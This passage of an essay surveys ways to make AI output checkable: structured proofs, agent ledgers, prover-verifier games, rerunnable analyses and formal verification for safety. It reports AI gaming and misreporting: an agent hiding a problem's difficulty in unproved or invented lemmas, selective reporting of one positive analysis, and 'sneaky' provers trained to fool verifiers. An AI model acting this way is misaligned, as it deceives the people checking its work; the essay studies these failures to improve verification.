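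Lamport illustrates the benefit with a well-known textbook's half-page proof of a basic theorem about infinite sets. He had once found that the proof was wrong, but when he later reread it several times, he could not see the error. Rewriting it in structured form exposed the mistake within minutes. The structured form requires the author to state what each step depends on.

Few mathematicians write this way because it is laborious. The labour is no obstacle for AI systems, and some now keep a similar record. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that enters each assumption, derivation and computation in a *ledger*. Every entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. Agents can add entries but not delete them, so a rejected step stays visible beside its replacement. Entries for computations include the code and output, and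 anyone can rerun them.

A separate AI model checks a single step using only that step's entry and the entries it lists. This restriction is useful because if a derivation relies on something it doesn't list, the checker can't see the missing support and has a reason to reject the step. But only the steps that the solving agent considers pivotal get this check, and an agent that misunderstands a problem may also misjudge which steps matter.

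Morgensztern and colleagues therefore add a review of the whole, in which another model works back from the answer through the dependencies to the original problem. It looks for missing steps, unstated assumptions and reliance on rejected entries, and the researcher receives the answer only if it passes this review. They say the result isn't a formal proof, since every reviewer is a language model. They aim to let a physicist find the assumption behind a conclusion, which is useful in a field where some inputs are rules of thumb that nobody could state in Lean.

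*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for long mathematical proofs. The system splits a proof into sections, records which sections depend on which, and has a reviewer check each one. A global verifier then reads the assembled proof. Lin and colleagues added this step because sections that are each plausible may not form a valid proof when combined. One section may use another's result under the wrong assumptions, notation may change between sections, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not match the original problem. A Lean project with the right final statement would catch all of these errors mechanically.

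On 300 research-level problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct proof 30.3% of the time on its own and 54.0% of the time within this system. The figure rose to 71.0% when AI critics chose between the proof from that run and one from a run by another model. At least one of the two proofs was right for 77.3% of the problems, so the critics sometimes chose a wrong proof over a right one. These scores come from an automated grader that agreed with experts a little over 90% of the time.

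### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can judge, instead of converting the answers afterwards. In a *prover-verifier game*, a small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model, the prover, earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, which must be correct in the prover's helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. The next verifier then trains on solutions from both roles. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

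The method made the prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. A user may prefer the less accurate model if its answers can be checked, but most developers would find it hard to sell a model that is wrong twice as often.

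Kim and Lee propose to separate the two tasks by first training a *solver* for correctness alone. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must keep the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. A sneaky translator, which has the right answer and so can avoid it, writes convincing wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from. Kim and Lee prove that in the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones.

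In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained in the older way was right on 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the older prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Real training only approximates the equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't certify the answers that a trained verifier accepts.

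The translator may also reach the solver's answer by a different route, as ChatGPT did when it replaced a faulty factorisation with a correct one in Lean. Such a translation is enough for a reader who needs only the answer, but it doesn't show how the solver reasoned, which a reader might want to know when judging whether to trust the solver on the next problem.

### Sources and rerunnable analyses

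Reports and empirical research rarely allow proofs, but an AI system can attach a source to every factual claim and a data file and program to every calculated figure. Suppose a report says that a new bus lane cut average journey times by 12%. A checker can run the program to see whether it produces 12%, then read each source to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Rerunning the program takes minutes. Checking 200 sources at three minutes each takes ten hours, but several people or AI agents can easily split the work.

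These checks can certify that the stated method produces the figure from the file and, if the readers are careful, that the sources contain what the report attributes to them. They can't certify that the bus lane caused the change, because roadworks on the route might have ended in the same month. They also don't show that the sources are right or that the report includes the studies that found no effect. Scoring a text fact by fact has the same weakness.

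A calculation can rerun perfectly and still mislead. If an AI agent tries 20 independent analyses of data with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent can then report only the positive result, with flawless code for it. A complete record of every run, like the ledger in Solver Agent, would reveal the other 19. Fixing the analysis plan before anybody sees the data also helps.

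A literature review can come with its search terms, the full list of results and a reason for each exclusion. Another person can then repeat the search and check the exclusions one at a time. As with a register of drug trials, checking individual parts can address some of the selection problem, but somebody still has to judge whether the search terms were broad enough.

### How far proof should go

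Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, wants AI output to normally come with a proof. Anthropic expects that in mathematics, a formal proof will accompany, but not replace, each write-up intended for human readers. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that scores on test-based coding benchmarks become less informative as models saturate them, because no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that merely looks plausible.

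The Guaranteed Safe AI programme extends this idea to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The programme has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

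Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that matter most arise in the physical world. To prove that a new molecule won't harm anyone, engineers would need a model of the human body far beyond any that exists, and measurements of real bodies to put into it. Participants in the later discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* raise a related concern about "semantic gaps", the differences between what a proof describes and what actually runs, such as those a compiler bug introduces.

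Engineers can prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose per hour. This is an exact claim about a program, and AI systems have made such claims much easier to prove. The proof can't establish that the dose is safe for a particular patient, which is a medical claim that depends on the patient's weight, meals and other drugs. But it narrows what doctors have to judge, since they can consider one maximum dose instead of everything the software might do. Engineers also have to test whether the motor delivers the dose that the software orders.

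For mathematics and for software with a short specification, de Moura's position now looks right, and the objection that proofs cost too much is getting weaker. Dickson's objection is strongest for claims such as "this system will not help anyone start an epidemic", where both the model of the world and the definition of "help" are in doubt, and cheaper proofs don't make either easier to write. A certificate under the Guaranteed Safe AI programme could still be valuable for a narrow system such as the pump, if people treat the world model as a list of assumptions to test. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has written a specification that covers the harms that matter.

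### Errors that move to where no check looks

AI developers train models on work that passes checks, and users keep the attempts that pass. Both practices favour any work that passes, including work with errors that the checks can't detect.

Suppose a check catches about 99% of wrong attempts, and an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at a moderately hard task. Fifty are right, and the check catches 940 of the wrong ones and misses ten. Sixty attempts pass, and one in six of those is wrong. Now suppose the task is harder, so that only one attempt is right. The check catches 989 wrong attempts and again misses ten, so ten of the eleven that pass are wrong. The check still catches about 99% of wrong attempts, but passing it is much weaker evidence that an attempt is right. If developers then train the model on the attempts that passed, it learns mostly from errors that the check misses.

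A sound check passes no wrong attempt, so a result that passes can be trusted however many attempts were made and however hard the task was. Lean comes close to this for the formal statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed drafts that AI raters had ranked highest for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when told not to. Other drafts depended on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as established results. In a prose paper, either kind of lemma could have passed as a routine citation. Lean accepted none of these drafts as finished, because each still had an unproved lemma.

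Errors can remain even when a check is sound, as with the Dafny programs that met weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. To prevent something similar, AlphaProof Nexus marks which parts of a file the agent may edit, and a separate program confirms that the theorem's statement hasn't changed. This works if the original statement was correct.

When the checker is a person or a language model, training can make errors harder to see as well as move them. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That prover was trained to deceive, but a model rewarded for convincing its graders could also produce errors that are harder to spot, without anyone intending it. Training a verifier against a sneaky prover helps it only with the tricks that the prover finds.

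Developers can measure the problem by keeping one check out of both training and selection. For example, experts could pick 50 works at random from those that passed the routine checks and examine each as a whole, including the parts those checks don't cover. If all 50 are right, the experts can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all passed works of that kind are wrong. Such an audit is slow and depends on experts who can recognise the errors. It also loses its value if developers train the model on the results and then reuse the same audit, because the model would then learn to pass that check too.
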